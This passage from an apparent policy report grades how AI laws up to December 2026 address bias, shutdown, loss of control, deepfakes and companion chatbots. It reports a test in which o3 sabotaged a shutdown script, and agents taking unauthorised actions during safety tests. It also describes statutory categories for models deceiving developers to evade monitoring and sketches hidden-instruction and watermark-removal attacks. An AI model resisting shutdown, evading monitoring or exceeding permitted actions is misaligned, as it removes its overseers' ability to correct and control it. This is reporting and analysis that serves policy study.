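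Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. The rulings matter because Local Law 144 does not regulate vendors, even though vendors usually build the model and control the data an auditor needs. If the agency theory holds, older law may cover vendors that the new audit law does not.

State officials can also require bias testing under older laws that are not specific to AI. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged, among other things, that it had failed to test its lending models for disparate impact. The settlement requires Earnest to do this testing. The case is one of the clearest examples of an authority treating O'Reilly's tenth question as a legal duty.

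The federal government has moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact enforcement the lowest possible priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination law, then decided to close its remaining disparate impact complaints. In December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. Federal purchasing terms still cover bias, but mostly political slant.

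Disparate impact in employment remains illegal despite these steps, under a ban Congress wrote into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Applicants can still sue, and states can go further. New Jersey's rules on disparate impact, for example, specifically mention automated hiring tools, according to the National Law Review. But the federal retreat makes disparate impact harder to prove, because an applicant usually sees only their own rejection, while a federal agency could have demanded the employer's records on all applicants.

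### Data and monitoring under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to O'Reilly's two questions about data. Article 10 requires the data behind a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the people and places where the provider intends the system to be used. A provider that trained a CV-sorting program on applicants in one country would have to consider whether it suits applicants in another. If providers find biases that could harm people's rights or lead to illegal discrimination, they must take appropriate measures to prevent and reduce them.

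Article 72 covers drift by requiring a provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life and use this to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The article does not specifically require results for each group, so a provider could notice that its system had become less accurate overall but miss that nearly all the new errors affected women.

The Act covers error rates in less detail. A provider's technical documentation must give the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which it is meant to be used, and regulators can demand to see that documentation. But the Act sets no limit on how much accuracy may differ between groups.

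All these duties are part of the postponed high-risk regime, so they are grade 2. Article 72 is outside the chapter whose dates changed, so its start date is uncertain for the same reason as that of the right to an explanation in Article 86.

### Why unequal error rates have no legal limit

A legislator who wanted a limit would first have to choose which errors to count. Suppose a bank uses software to flag borrowers who will default, and it has two groups of 1,000 borrowers, with 200 future defaulters in the first and 100 in the second. The software catches 80% of the defaulters in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group will default. The groups are equal on both measures.

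| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who will default | 200 | 100 |
| Defaulters flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Reliable borrowers wrongly flagged | 40 of 800 | 20 of 900 |
| Rate of wrongful flags | 5.0% | 2.2% |

Yet a reliable borrower in the first group is more than twice as likely to be flagged by mistake. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that the three measures cannot all be equal across groups if the groups have different default rates and the software makes mistakes. Legislators could still require equality on one measure or allow a moderate gap in each, but they would have to specify which people it is most important not to misjudge. Most legislatures have instead used words like "appropriate" and "reasonable".

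Employers also lack the data to count their wrongful rejections, because they rarely learn how rejected applicants would have done in the job. Selection rates need only a list of who applied and who advanced, which is probably one reason New York chose them. Even these rates can be unreliable for small groups, such as the 17 Native American women in the city's example.

American law also limits how an employer can respond when a bias audit finds a disparity. Since 1991, it has barred employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex. A strict limit on disparities could push employers towards these practices. They can look for a less discriminatory test instead, but one may not exist or may predict performance less well.

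A 2023 draft rule from Colorado's insurance regulator would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, and to investigate further if approval rates differed by five percentage points or more. New York prohibits such estimates in its audits. Like the four-fifths rule, Colorado's five-point threshold would only have triggered more testing, and it applied to approval rates, not error rates.

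Regulators have found it easier to punish a company for failing to check for errors than for the errors themselves. In its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the FTC alleged that the company had not tested its facial recognition for accuracy before using it and had not tracked false matches afterwards. It also alleged that false alerts were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas. Besides banning Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, the settlement required it to test any similar system, including for errors linked to race or sex. The settlement set no maximum error rate. Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, so the order now has little practical effect.

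### Grades as of December 2026

| Item | Main rule | Grade | Match and reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative training data | AI Act Article 10 | 2 | Close; high-risk systems only |
| Sources of bias | AI Act Article 10 | 2 | Close; high-risk systems only |
| Fairness across groups | State law applied to Earnest | 4 | Close; one lender. Local Law 144 is at 3 |
| Error rates by group | FTC order against Rite Aid | 4 | Partial; one company. The AI Act's documentation duty is at 2 |
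| Monitoring for drift | FTC order against Rite Aid | 4 | Partial; one company. AI Act Article 72 is at 2 |

The three 4s here are weaker than the 4s for privacy because each depends on a settlement with one company. If we counted only rules that apply to a whole industry or place, error rates would get a 2 and fairness across groups a 3. Drift would get a 2, or a 3 if we counted New York's yearly audits as monitoring.

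The Comptroller's staff applied Local Law 144's requirements to 32 companies, so a grader could also argue for a 4, but the staff were auditing the city and reported only potential violations by the companies. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to test their data for unintended bias before they launch a system. Counting it could raise the two items on data to 3, but it is an internal government policy and does not bind private companies.

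## Security, shutdown and loss of control

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish how they deal with the risk of a model escaping their control. This risk relates to evil genies and the singularity, which were the most speculative issues on Bossmann's 2016 list apart from robot rights and seemed unlikely to lead to legislation. The EU AI Act's stop button requirement, a much more ordinary idea, will not apply until December 2027.

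### Mistakes, attacks and abuse

Bossmann's example of "artificial stupidity" was that random patterns of dots can make a machine see things that are not there. Article 15 of the AI Act covers this problem quite closely. It requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use and make the system resilient to faults, for example with a backup. Where relevant, they must also guard against several kinds of attack:

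- data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data
- model poisoning, in which someone tampers with a ready-made component
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the system err, like Bossmann's dots
- attempts to extract confidential information from the model

If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must also limit the risk that the system's biased outputs become its new training data.

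O'Reilly's first question was whether the team had listed the ways people could attack or abuse the technology. Article 9 of the AI Act similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as those of normal use. Together with Article 15, this would probably require the maker of a CV-sorting program to consider applicants who hide instructions to the software in white text. Both articles belong to the postponed high-risk regime, so they are at grade 2.

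Accuracy has already featured in one enforcement case, the FTC's action against Rite Aid over facial recognition.

### Voluntary promises, 2023 and 2024

The rules for frontier models grew out of promises by the companies that make them. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test their models internally and externally before release, share information about risks, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The commitments had no reporting deadlines or penalties.

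Several companies then wrote safety frameworks. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In each, the company names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, describes how it will test models for it, and sets out the safeguards required if a model has it.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. Some news reports misleadingly called this a "kill switch", although the companies had not promised a way to turn anything off. Each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them.

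### The largest models under the AI Act

The EU was the first to make these practices legal duties. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each do 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would reach that number in about 12 days. California's threshold is 10²⁶, which would take the same chips about 116 days.

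According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model is not dangerous despite its size, and the Commission can also designate smaller models that are dangerous.

INNOQ's *Article 55* summarises the four duties that follow. Providers must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and keep the model and its hardware secure. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law.

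The duties began on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. It replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines for a first report:

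| Incident | Deadline under the Code |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Code also names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A signatory must therefore assess whether it could lose the ability to shut its model down, but the Code does not require a particular off switch.

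Signing the Code is optional. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and demonstrate its compliance another way.

Few other governments have gone this far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that matter as markets or rule-makers but have no frontier developer of their own. Only 22% of the relevant provisions in the study were in binding law, and only the EU required model developers to carry out evaluations. The sample excludes the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models.

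### The off switch in SB 1047

California's legislature came close to adopting O'Reilly's shutdown question in full. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. Before starting to train one, a developer would have had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping three things:

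- the training of the model
- the model itself, where the developer controls it
- all derivatives of the model that the developer controls, such as fine-tuned copies

The developer's published safety protocol had to describe when it would shut down a model. Before doing so, it had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, since a hospital or power company might depend on the model. The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run a model.

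This matched the O'Reilly question more closely than Article 14 of the AI Act, which gives the stop function to the system's overseer instead of its developer. Article 14 is stricter in another way. According to *Article 14 human oversight*, the system must be able to "come to a halt in a safe state". If software controls a water supply, freezing every valve might not be safe.

The shutdown duty in SB 1047 would probably have been easy to meet for a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, since the developer can already cut off access. The difficulty was with models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall every copy. Developers of open models objected to early drafts for this reason, and the words "controlled by a developer" addressed the objection by excluding those copies.

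SB 1047 might have covered Bossmann's worry that an advanced machine would anticipate an attempt to pull the plug, because a developer whose model could prevent its own shutdown would not have had the shutdown capability that the bill required. This worry is less hypothetical than it was in 2016. In May 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, instructed OpenAI's o3 model to allow a shutdown during a series of maths problems. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown script instead. The test was artificial, and a script that a model can edit is a weak off switch, but the result shows that a developer can have an off switch without being able to rely on it.

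### The veto and what California kept

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected to choosing models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and so would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. The message did not mention the shutdown duty.

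Newsom then convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025. He signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exactly a year after the veto. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch".

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan and follow it | Yes | Yes |
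| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Yes | No |
| Not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Report safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Protect whistleblowers | All employees, and some contractors and advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |
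| Duties for computing clusters | Yes | No |

The objections in the veto message do not explain these changes well. SB 53 still selects models by computing power, at the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It replaced the $100 million cost test with a test of whether the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, which is also a measure of size. Its requirements still do not depend on where a model is used. Newsom accepted a threshold similar to the one in SB 1047 once the bill mostly required disclosure.

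Under SB 53, a company's own promises can still create a shutdown duty. A large developer must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it responds to critical safety incidents. If it promises there to take a misbehaving model offline, it can be fined for failing to do so, though it may leave that promise out of the framework.

Outside the EU, shutdown provisions are still mostly soft law. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a non-binding report for the World Internet Conference in China, recommends keeping options for human takeover, rollback and shutdown wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse.

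### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was similarly cut back after it passed. The version the legislature approved in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text omits the ban on release. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the final law also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

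The remaining provisions are close to SB 53, with a few additions. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of the 15 days in SB 53. It prohibits a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that names its owners and a contact for officials. A new office in the state's financial regulator, funded by the developers, will run the system and can add reporting requirements without a new statute.

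Illinois restored the audit that California had dropped. Its bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit a significant step beyond the other two states' laws.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor with experience of frontier model safety each year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises without taking notes. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency, explain any material deviations, and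 assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

| Law | Models covered | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
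| SB 1047, California | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California | Over 10²⁶ operations | 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Over 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Safety Measures Act, Illinois | Over 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

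All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The heavier duties, such as publishing a framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million under the AI Act, but at most $1 million per violation in California. SB 1047's highest penalties would have reached $100 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, though they applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

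All three states require every frontier developer to report incidents and publish basic information about new models, but their civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to large developers. Unless another law imposes a consequence, those duties are closer to grade 1 for a smaller developer, such as a company with revenue of $400 million.

The three state laws may matter well beyond those states. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws a de facto national standard, since developers offer the same models everywhere. That is probably true of published frameworks, which anyone can read, but less true of whistleblower rights and reports to state officials.

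### How evil genies got into a statute

Bossmann's evil genie was a system that ends cancer by killing everyone. No legislature could regulate that directly, because it would have to decide what a machine intended and whether it had understood its instructions. SB 53 avoids both questions by describing conduct and damage. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

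- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them, without meaningful human oversight
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

The first is a severe version of Bossmann's security issue. The second would cover the genie that kills everyone to end cancer, since that would be murder if a human did it. The third is close to the singularity issue, which was about how people could control something more intelligent than themselves. The statute does not mention intelligence. It uses the amount of computing power used in training as a rough substitute, because a developer can know that amount before it knows what the model can do.

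SB 53 also requires large developers to cover the risks of models they use only internally, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". They must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions.

Company frameworks had already turned vague fears into capabilities that a team could test for, so legislators could require companies to describe and publish the tests. But none of the three states requires a developer to remain in control of its model. A company complies with these laws if it assesses the risk honestly, publishes its assessment and follows its own framework, even if the risk turns out to be high.

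### Incidents that nobody has to report

The definition of a reportable incident is narrower than the definition of a risk. Under SB 53, a developer must report four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
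4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53 apparently does not require a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if the thief has not yet hurt anyone with the model. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and the EU's Code gives signatories five days to report.

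Only the fourth kind covers near misses, and only those that involve deception. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers described AI agents that took unauthorised actions against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted 19 such events in ten test runs. California would probably not require most such events to be reported unless someone was hurt or the agent had deceived its developer.

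Incident reporting is also uncommon internationally. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Whether the laws only copy company practice

A common view is that these laws mostly codify what leading companies were already doing, and the legislatures partly agree. In SB 53, the legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the creation, use and publication of safety frameworks as best practice. New York's law repeats this finding almost word for word. SB 53 also allows a developer to meet the transparency requirement through its system card, the document that companies were already publishing with most new models.

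In Seoul, the companies committed not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. SB 53 does not require this, but a company that includes the promise in its framework must keep it while the framework is in force. The company can revise its framework at any time if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate, voluntary document. Anthropic, for example, wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 and continued to treat its older Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

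Defenders of the laws reply that companies had followed their own practices unevenly. In SB 53, the legislature also found that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. In March 2025, for instance, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its model card. SB 53 requires developers to have the report ready when they release a new model to the public, so a similar delay could now lead to a fine.

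Other duties had little precedent in the voluntary commitments. Developers must report incidents to the state. They also face penalties for materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their own framework, whereas a company that exaggerated its safety testing in 2023 risked mostly embarrassment.

SB 53's whistleblower protections are probably the clearest addition. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for safety concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who raises one. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These protections cover only staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, so other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Whistleblower protection became binding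 even though few of the guidelines that Hagendorff reviewed mentioned it.

Companies' reactions to SB 53 are weak evidence of whether it requires real changes. In *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, Shen and Lim describe AI companies as divided over the law, and say Anthropic supported it early but would still prefer consistent federal rules. A company might oppose the law because it requires real changes, or only because it dislikes different rules in different states.

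The claim is largely correct for frameworks and system cards, which make up most of the text of SB 53, but mostly wrong for incident reports, whistleblower protection and the Illinois audit. Even where a law copies existing practice, it makes the practice harder to abandon, which may matter more as competition between developers increases.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and only the European Commission can fine developers under Article 55 of the AI Act, a power it has had for four months.

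Outsiders can still compare a company's conduct with its published framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows a weakness in making companies follow rules they write themselves, since a company can benefit from its own unclear wording. The allegation does not affect the grade, because a private group's allegation is not enforcement.

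Much of the evidence is also confidential. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and whistleblower reports from the state's public records law. The state's first anonymised summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027. Illinois has until 2029 to publish its first report on incidents.

### Grades as of December 2026

The scores of 3 in this table are based on the laws' start dates, so a published penalty or ruling under one of these laws would raise the corresponding item to a 4.

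| Item | Main rule | Grade | Match and reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to attack or abuse the technology | AI Act Article 55 | 3 | Partial; largest general-purpose models. Article 9 is at 2 |
| Shutting software down | AI Act Article 14 | 2, or 3 if we count emergency stops on machinery | Fairly close; high-risk systems |
| Artificial stupidity | FTC order against Rite Aid | 4 | Partial; one company. AI Act Article 15 is closer but at 2 |
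| Security | AI Act Article 55 and SB 53 | 3 | Partial; severe misuse of the largest models |
| Evil genies | SB 53 | 3 | Partial; large developers must assess and disclose the risk |
| Singularity | SB 53 | 3 | Loose; large developers must describe how they manage loss of control |

A 3 for the singularity seems more reasonable than a 1, because SB 53 requires developers to explain how they try to keep control, and a developer that publishes such an explanation and then ignores it can be fined. A strict grader could still give it a 1, because Bossmann was concerned with keeping control and the law requires only the explanation. This duty is much weaker than the one a legislature would create by adopting O'Reilly's shutdown question for frontier models, as California's nearly did.

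## Deepfakes, labelling and companion chatbots

None of the thirteen O'Reilly questions mentions synthetic media, although people had been posting deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people) since late 2017. A team that carefully considered the first question, about ways to abuse the technology, might have thought of them. Bossmann's 2016 list came closer with its third issue, humanity. Bossmann wrote in the World Economic Forum article that bots "can channel virtually unlimited resources into building relationships", and called tech addiction a new frontier of human dependency. That worry has held up better than the article's main example, a chatbot that Bossmann wrongly said had fooled more than half of the judges in a 2015 contest. The bot had fooled a third of them, in 2014.

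Legislators passed rules on deepfakes, labelling and companion chatbots quickly once they took up these subjects. Most of the rules date from 2025 and 2026, and several already apply. The AI Act's requirements on training data and stop buttons are older but do not yet apply.

### The 48-hour rule

In October 2023 a pupil in Aledo, Texas, used AI to turn ordinary photos of girls at the school into nudes and shared them on Snapchat. One victim's family spent months trying to have the images removed and succeeded only after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The House passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

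The first of the act's two parts makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). This part binds the people who post the images and took effect immediately.

The second part binds platforms and took effect a year later. A website or app that hosts users' content must give people a way to report an intimate image, and remove the image and any identical copies it knows of within 48 hours of a valid request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. The FTC enforces this duty, and has opened a complaints website and sent companies warning letters, according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*. In September the agency was still explaining to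 victims how to complain, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026). The removal duty is at grade 3 because warning letters don't penalise anyone.

The 48-hour rule helps only after someone has published an image. It does not require the maker of an image generator to prevent its creation. The duty covers only identical copies, so a victim may have to report a cropped version separately.

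### Grok and the European ban

In late December 2025, users of the social network X found they could reply to a woman's photo and have Grok, xAI's chatbot, edit it to undress her or put her in a bikini. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI first restricted the feature to paying users and then promised to block such edits of real people. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and in late January the European Commission opened an investigation of X under the EU's law on online platforms.

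The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus about five weeks before the scandal, without any new bans. The European Parliament and the member states each added a ban to their negotiating positions in March 2026, and the final text has two. One covers AI that generates realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026.

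How the bans work depends on who is involved:

- A provider may not sell or release a system intended for making such material.
- A provider of a general image generator breaks the rule if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against it.
- A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

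The European Union's preamble lists safeguards that could count, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. The safeguards must reflect the state of the art and demonstrably make abuse less likely. Providers must also correct reported misuse. Under the ban, the provider of a "nudify" app is therefore responsible for the outcome, while the provider of a general-purpose generator has something closer to a duty to take good precautions.

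The ban covers only depictions of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit acts, and the preamble excludes realistic, partly nude images in which no intimate parts are visible. Many of the Grok images in the scandal that led to the ban put women in bikinis. A generator that made only such images, and only of adults, would probably not break the new rule, though it might break privacy law or a national criminal law.

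Breaches of the AI Act's bans carry its highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Omnibus also gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive power over AI systems embedded in the largest platforms, so a new case about Grok on X would apparently go to that office rather than a national authority.

### From event to rule

The table counts months from an event that legislators or campaigners often cited. It includes two laws on companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner.

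| Event | Rule | Months to adoption | Months until it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes of pupils in Texas, October 2023 | TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal duty | 19 | 31 |
| Grok images, January 2026 | AI Act, new bans | 6 | 11 |
| Death of a Florida teenager, February 2024 | California, SB 243 | 20 | 23 |
| Death of a Colorado teenager, November 2023 | Colorado, HB 26-1263 | Over 24 | At least 38 |

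By comparison, more than six and a half years will separate the Commission's proposal of the stop-button requirement from the date it applies.

These intervals depend heavily on the starting date. If we count from 2019, when an app called DeepNude digitally undressed women in photos, the European ban took seven years. The EU was also quick partly because a bill amending the AI Act was already before Parliament, so legislators could add a few paragraphs to it instead of drafting a new one. Minnesota's legislature passed its ban on nudification in spring 2026, but the bill dates from 2025, before the Grok scandal. Testing whether scandals predict laws in general would require including scandals that led to none.

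### Visible labels and machine-readable marks

Laws on labelling synthetic content use two techniques, visible labels and machine-readable marks. A visible label is one a person can see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of a video. A machine-readable mark is meant for software and can be either metadata (information stored in the file alongside the picture) or a watermark (a faint pattern in the pixels, the sound or the choice of words).

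Article 50 of the AI Act divides these duties between providers and deployers. The provider of a generator must add a machine-readable mark to its output. A deployer who publishes a deepfake must tell the audience that it is artificial by the time they first see it. Art and satire need only a disclosure that does not spoil the work. Deployers must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Providers must also make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious.

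Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. A&O Shearman notes one exception, for generators already on the market by then, which had until 2 December to start marking their output. The Commission had proposed February 2027 for these systems, so the legislators shortened the delay. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the Commission has published guidelines and that there is a voluntary code of practice on marking.

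China's labelling measures took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025, along with a mandatory technical standard. The text of a label on an image must be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side. Platforms must check uploads and sort them into three groups. They label a post as AI-generated if its metadata contains a mark, as "possibly" AI-generated if there is no mark but the user says that AI made the content, and as "suspected" if the platform itself detects signs of AI. California's AI Transparency Act has applied since August 2026 to generators with more than a million monthly users.

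| Law | Visible label | Machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Deployers must disclose deepfakes | Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text |
| China's labelling measures | Providers must add one where content could mislead the public | Providers must put their name or code and a content number in the metadata |
| California AI Transparency Act | Providers must offer users the option | Providers must embed their name, the system, the time and an identifier in images, video and audio |

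California also requires providers to offer a free tool that lets anyone check whether the provider's system made a file. From January 2027, large platforms there must show users any provenance data they find.

### How marks get lost

Metadata is easy to lose, even by accident. A screenshot does not copy it, and many platforms delete it when they process an upload. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* posted an AI-generated video with standard provenance metadata on eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, and the notice was hidden in the description.

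Watermarks are sturdier because they are part of the content. They usually survive compression and light cropping, but a determined attacker can remove them. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao et al., 2024) describes a two-step attack. The attacker adds random noise to the picture to obscure the watermark, then has an image model reconstruct a clean version. The result looks almost the same to a person. Against one watermark known for its resilience, the attack removed 93% to 99% of the marks, while older methods removed at most 3%.

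A person who runs an open model on their own computer can often switch off the watermark without an attack, by deleting a line of code.

Article 50 requires marks to be robust only "as far as this is technically feasible", and California's statute has a similar limit. Marks are therefore most useful on content from those who are not trying to hide anything, such as advertisers and newspapers. They do little to stop fraudsters, and they do not help victims of sexual deepfakes, who are harmed even if everyone knows the picture is fake. Legislators therefore had good reason to ban sexual deepfakes instead of relying on labels.

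### Companion chatbots

In November 2023 Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Thornton, Colorado, died by suicide, less than a year after starting to use AI chatbots. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on the app Character.AI. Setzer's mother sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family. Both companies denied responsibility. Character.AI and Google, its co-defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' cases, so no court has decided whether the chatbot caused those deaths.

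California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, has applied since January 2026. Colorado's HB 26-1263 will apply from 2027. The details of Colorado's law here come mostly from *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

| | California, SB 243 | Colorado, HB 26-1263 |
|---|---|---|
| Bots covered | Human-like bots that can sustain a relationship over several conversations | Any bot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions such as business uses |
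| Disclosure | If a reasonable person could take the bot for a human | To all users |
| Self-harm | A published protocol for referring users to crisis services | A protocol that also escalates repeated or severe warning signs |
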